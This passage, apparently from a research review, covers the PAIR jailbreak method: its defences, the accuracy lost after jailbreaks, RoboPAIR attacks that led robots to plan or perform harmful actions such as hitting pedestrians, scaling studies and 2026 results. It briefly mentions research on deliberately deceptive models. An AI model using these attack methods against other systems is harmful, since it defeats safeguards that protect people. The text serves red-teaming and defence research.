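In another of their experiments, TAP's success on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4% when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. GPT-3.5 kept marking failed attempts as successes, and these false positives ended the average run after about four queries.

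### Defences

The July 2024 revision tested two defences on Vicuna by resending prompts that PAIR had already found. SmoothLLM, a character-scrambling defence by four of PAIR's authors, cut the success rate from 88% to 39%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, cut it only to 81%. The filter is designed to catch gibberish, so it was unlikely to stop PAIR's readable prompts.

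In an appendix to the same paper, Chao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "no defense algorithm has yet been shown to mitigate the PAIR attack". This is hard to reconcile with a defence that stopped more than half of the successful prompts.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, though, because it reused old prompts and the attacker couldn't adapt to the defences. A real attacker would run PAIR against the protected model, read its refusals and adjust. The JailbreakBench paper also reused old prompts in its defence tests, and for this reason it calls the results a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. The prompts that got through in the experiment also don't prove that plain-language attacks are hard to stop, since both defences were mainly aimed at gibberish suffixes.

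Other defences did better in those tests. Replacing about one word in twenty with a synonym cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 22%, so its prompts were more fragile than one might expect from ordinary English. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains, cut the success rate to zero.

The GPT-3.5 results look suspicious because the perplexity filter appeared to reduce PAIR's success from 71% to 17%, even though it had no effect on Vicuna. Every other defence also produced a large drop. Perhaps many of the prompts would have failed on a second try even without a defence, because the model's answers varied or OpenAI had updated it.

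Mehrotra and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which PAIR attacked models whose replies had to pass through a filter, Llama Guard. PAIR's success rate fell from 60% to 39% on GPT-4 and from 78% to 76% on GPT-4o, but doubled from 24% to 48% on Claude 3 Opus. The filter can hardly have made Claude easier to jailbreak, so results on 50 requests must vary a lot between runs.

### The jailbreak tax

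These success rates are a poor guide to whether the jailbroken answers are correct. Few judges, human or automatic, could tell dangerous instructions that work from plausible ones that don't, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare the answers with.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They used a system prompt or further training to make models refuse 1,000 school-level maths problems, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. When a jailbreak got past the refusal, they could check the answers and compare their accuracy with the original model's.

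They define the jailbreak tax as

(base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. An attack that often fails to get any answer can therefore still have a low tax. A tax of zero means the jailbroken model is as accurate as the original, and a tax of 100% means it gets everything wrong.

PAIR had one of the highest taxes of the eight attacks tested. On the school-level problems, with Llama 3.1 70B as the target, its tax was 91%. The original model got 93.9% of these problems right, so after the PAIR jailbreak it got only about 8% right. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR's tax was more than 80%. Some other attacks, such as filling the prompt with many examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the refusal training did not cause PAIR's loss of accuracy.

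The likely cause is that PAIR rewrites the request. A story wrapped around a maths problem can distract the model, and a careless paraphrase can change the problem itself. Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version of PAIR that told the attacker to change only the context and leave the question alone. Maths problems may be an unusually harsh test of PAIR, because changing one number makes the answer wrong, while a request for a phishing email can keep its meaning through a lot of rewording.

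The tax was much lower in a test that relied on a model's own safety training. The researchers reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. PAIR got answers to more than 99% of these, and the largest loss of accuracy for any attack was 26%. To allow for the strange wording, they compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

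Across the attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between success rate and tax, so one can't be used to estimate the other. Suppose a model normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If an attack with an 80% tax gets it to answer 90 of the 100, only about 16 of those answers would be right. A developer would still want to fix all 90 failures to refuse, but someone estimating how much help an attacker could get should start from the 16 correct answers.

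## October 2024 to 2026: robots, scaling studies and tests of current models

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a version of PAIR adapted to attack language models that control robots. A chatbot's answer can be useless and still count as a jailbreak, but an attack on a robot succeeds only if the robot carries out the command. Robey, Hassani and Pappas, from the PAIR team, wrote the paper with Zachary Ravichandran, a doctoral student in Penn's robotics laboratory, and Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn's engineering school.

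### RoboPAIR

In a typical robot of this kind, a language model turns the user's instruction into a plan or short program. The program calls functions from the robot's application programming interface (API), the fixed list of commands its software accepts.

PAIR does poorly against robots for two reasons. Its prompts tend to ask for information, such as a story or a tutorial, when the attacker needs an action. When a prompt does produce code, the code often calls functions that don't exist or doesn't account for obstacles around the robot.

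RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's loop but gives the attacker model the robot's API and examples of harmful actions. It also changes the judge's instructions so that the judge gives weight to code, and adds a fourth model, a syntax checker, which scores each reply from 1 to 10 on whether the robot could run it. In the experiments, the search stopped early only if the judge and the checker both gave a 10. Chao and colleagues had suggested that difficult targets might need manual changes to PAIR's prompt templates, and RoboPAIR consists largely of such changes.

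GPT-4 served as the attacker, the judge and the checker, in a single conversation of up to ten rounds. The researchers tested each of three systems on seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and repeated each task five times. Two human experts checked the results.

| System | Direct request | Same request with less context | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
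| Nvidia Dolphins, a self-driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot using GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR's 100% success rate is a big improvement on PAIR, whose five successes on the Jackal all came from one task, covert surveillance. But the third column shows that when a robot refused, the researchers could simply ask again with fewer details about the situation, and this worked almost every time. The perfect score is therefore better evidence that the robots' safeguards were weak than that RoboPAIR is strong. Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether automated attacks on robots are "even necessary". They argue that harm in robotics depends on context, since walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way.

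The three systems also had different tests for success. Dolphins only had to write a dangerous driving plan, without moving a vehicle, while the Go2 had to physically perform the action. Users can reach the Go2's language model only by voice, so the team first got the robot to reveal its system prompt. They then ran RoboPAIR on OpenAI's models with that prompt and read the results aloud to the robot. They weren't sure which GPT model the Go2 used, so they repeated the search with GPT-4. RoboPAIR again succeeded in all 35 attempts, and PAIR succeeded in 13 of 35.

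Before publication, Robey and colleagues sent a draft to Nvidia, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies. Penn was working with the companies on safety testing, according to the engineering school's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024). In the paper, the team thanks all three manufacturers for discussing the findings, though none of them replied to Choi's request for comment for *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. The team judged that publishing carried no imminent catastrophic risk, partly because an attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2.

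RoboPAIR has a closer formal link to the ASSET Center than PAIR does. The RoboPAIR paper's acknowledgements list the centre as a supporter, alongside the National Science Foundation and an Army Research Laboratory programme, whereas PAIR's mention only Robey's fellowship. The centre also reposted Choi's IEEE Spectrum article.

### The gap between attacker and target

Earlier tests had suggested that PAIR works better with a stronger attacker model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied this across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using PAIR, TAP, PAP (a one-step persuasion method) and Crescendo, which works towards the harmful request over several turns.

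The attackers were 22 open models that the researchers had "unlocked" by training away their refusals with about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attack tried 50 requests from HarmBench. PAIR ran five streams of five rounds, and a request counted as jailbroken if HarmBench's judge marked any of the 25 replies as successful.

To measure general capability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. They converted each model's score p, the fraction of questions it answered correctly, to a logit:

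logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The capability gap is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

which is zero for equal models and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, the researchers took the most successful of the attacks for every attacker and fitted a straight line:

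logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The median line had a slope k of 1.73 and an intercept b of −0.79. When the two models are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

An attacker that scores 0.62, about the best in the study, has a predicted success rate of 5% against a target that scores 0.85. Their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, a gap of −1.245, so the predicted logit is 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79, or about −2.94. An attacker would need a score of about 0.72 to have an even chance against a target that scores 0.62.

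Panfilov and colleagues use the same line to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They assume a human score of 0.898, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a future model at 0.95. This forecast is the most speculative part of the study. It assumes that a person's score on a multiple-choice exam is a good measure of their skill at jailbreaking, and that people attack models roughly as these four programs do. People can also reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, which PAIR doesn't do.

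The fit has other weaknesses. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama-2, were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median. This is consistent with PAIR's earlier trouble with Llama-2 and suggests that heavy safety training can protect a model even from a far more capable attacker. MMLU-Pro is only a proxy for attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social science subjects than in technical ones, and a model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do much better than its MMLU-Pro score suggests. The line also describes the best of several attacks, so PAIR alone should do somewhat worse than the line predicts.

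In one of the study's experiments, on PAIR alone, the researchers changed the judge inside the loop while keeping the attacker fixed, first as Vicuna-7B and then as Llama-3-8B. More capable judges were better at picking out the most harmful of the 25 replies. But the share of requests with at least one jailbreak among the 25 stayed nearly constant, so a better judge did not lead the attacker to better prompts.

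This seems to conflict with TAP's sharp drop in performance with a weak evaluator. The results probably differ because false positives ended TAP's searches early, whereas Panfilov and colleagues scored every reply afterwards. The judge's scores seem to give the attacker little useful guidance, perhaps because the attacker can already read the target's refusal.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* has more recent results. Its author, Nicola Franco, heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco released the study in June 2026 and later revised it to add Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 and a new panel of judges.

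The benchmark has 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In the first round of tests, the attacker was Qwen3-32B, an open model with its refusals removed. An "attempt" in this study is a complete run of an attack on one request, so one PAIR attempt could use up to 96 queries.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.66% of 4,346 | 4.70% of 3,766 | no result |
| TAP | 8.52% of 7,826 | 5.02% of 7,826 | 8.75% of 7,826 |
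| PAP (one-step persuasion) | 3.00% of 7,826 | 0.42% of 7,826 | 7.63% of 7,826 |
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% of 46,956 | 0.04% of 46,956 | not run |

The fixed templates, such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play prompts, almost never worked, while attacks that generate a new prompt for each request did far better.

These rates count only jailbreaks confirmed by a panel of five models from different companies. During an attack, one model scored the replies and decided when to stop. The panel then reviewed every reply that model had flagged as a success, and at least four of the five had to agree. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's flagged successes on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those on Fable 5, compared with 54.4% and 59.9% for TAP.

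The first scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of PAIR's 4,346 attempts on Opus 4.8. A study that used only that scorer would have reported a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.66%, and PAIR would have seemed three times as effective as TAP. PAIR's long runs may be one reason for so many false alarms. About 1,800 runs on Opus 4.8 stopped at a reply that the panel later rejected, and some of them might have found a real jailbreak if they had continued.

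The panel has its own weaknesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged replies it reviewed, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. The panel also reviewed only replies that the first scorer had flagged. Franco read a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks and found the panel's verdicts reasonable, but nobody has checked the results by hand at scale.

This study doesn't show that TAP is a stronger attack than PAIR, although TAP had beaten PAIR on every model in tests by TAP's creators. TAP did slightly better in the table, but PAIR's campaigns were incomplete. They covered 38 of the benchmark's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the run. In four categories that both attacks seem to have covered fully on Opus 4.8, PAIR produced 250 confirmed jailbreaks and TAP 233. In three such categories on Fable 5, PAIR produced 156 and TAP 117. PAIR also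 had a higher query limit, since TAP's settings probably allowed no more than 36 queries per request.

PAIR's results also varied widely by subject. On cybersecurity requests, it succeeded 18.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% of the time against Fable 5.

Most of PAIR's successes came early, but they were somewhat more spread out than TAP's. If every run that the scorer never flagged used all 96 queries, those runs alone took more than 600 queries per confirmed jailbreak on Opus 4.8 and about 1,700 on Fable 5. Franco ran out of credits during the first attempt at the PAIR campaign on Fable 5.1 and abandoned it because of its cost, although low cost had been one of PAIR's main attractions in 2023.

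Across TAP and PAP together, attacks succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1, results that do not fit neatly with the idea that newer, more capable models are harder to jailbreak. Some of the increase could come from the attacker, because Franco had switched to a newer Qwen model. Fable 5 also returned empty replies, which can't count as jailbreaks, in 44% of these attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. But the gap under PAP remained large even among the attempts that got an answer.

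Franco tested the models through an API and did not simulate the filters, system prompts and monitoring that a company might add to a deployed product. These safeguards would lower the success rates, so the study measures the models' own resistance more than the risk from any particular product.

### PAIR in other researchers' experiments

By 2026 researchers were also using PAIR as a standard tool to study other questions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the written instructions for a red-teaming exercise affect what it finds. They needed an attack they could hold constant, and chose PAIR as a method of moderate strength. Simpler attacks had failed on their targets.

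They wrote 45 versions of the instructions from five real templates, then generated 100 attacks from each version against each of five open models, for 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. But whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on the template, so other differences between the templates could explain part of both results. The result for examples does agree with the 2024 PAIR ablation.

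Feffer and colleagues also estimated that changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). A PAIR score therefore depends on the wording of the task as well as on the two models. The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model. Success rates rose when it was the attacker and fell when it was the target, consistent with the capability-gap study.

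Their success rates are not comparable with those in the original 2023 PAIR paper. They counted any score of 6 or more on PAIR's ten-point scale as a success, while Chao and colleagues required a 10.

Researchers often use PAIR to test defences, but a test that includes it isn't necessarily hard. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) proposed SafeRemind, a defence for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. SafeRemind inserts a short safety reminder when the model becomes very confident about its next words. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1 7B with PAIR and three other attacks.

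Llama Guard 3 rated 91% of the replies to PAIR's prompts as safe when the model used SafeRemind. This is weak evidence that SafeRemind can withstand a successful PAIR attack, because even the undefended model scored higher under PAIR (68%) than when the researchers sent the harmful requests directly (53%). The undefended model refused less often under PAIR, in 13% of cases instead of 52%, so the prompts were getting answers. Perhaps many of them had drifted away from the harmful request, or Llama Guard 3 failed to recognise the harm once PAIR had reworded it.

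Researchers have also used PAIR to study why jailbreaks work. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how clearly a model's internal activity, before it begins to answer, distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and how strongly that activity pushes the model towards refusing. Plain harmful requests scored high on both measures. In a comparison on three models, PAIR's prompts still produced a fairly clear signal of harm but only a weak push to refuse. Prompts from another attack, ReNeLLM, weakened the signal of harm much more.

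This suggests that the model partly detects the harm behind PAIR's pretexts and answers anyway. The evidence is only a correlation between group averages, but it suggests that strengthening the link between detecting harm and refusing might be a defence. Weng and colleagues tried something similar by adding a reminder to the prompt when the two signals indicated that one was needed. Across eight models and several attacks, this cut the success rate from 96% to 35% for prompts that had previously worked.

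There is less evidence of how AI companies use PAIR. Robey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was "widely used to stress test production LLMs", naming Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They cited Meta's technical report on Llama 3, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model and Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agents* is a research paper about models deliberately trained to be deceptive, so it is poor support for a claim about production models. All three documents date from 2024, so they don't show what the companies do now.
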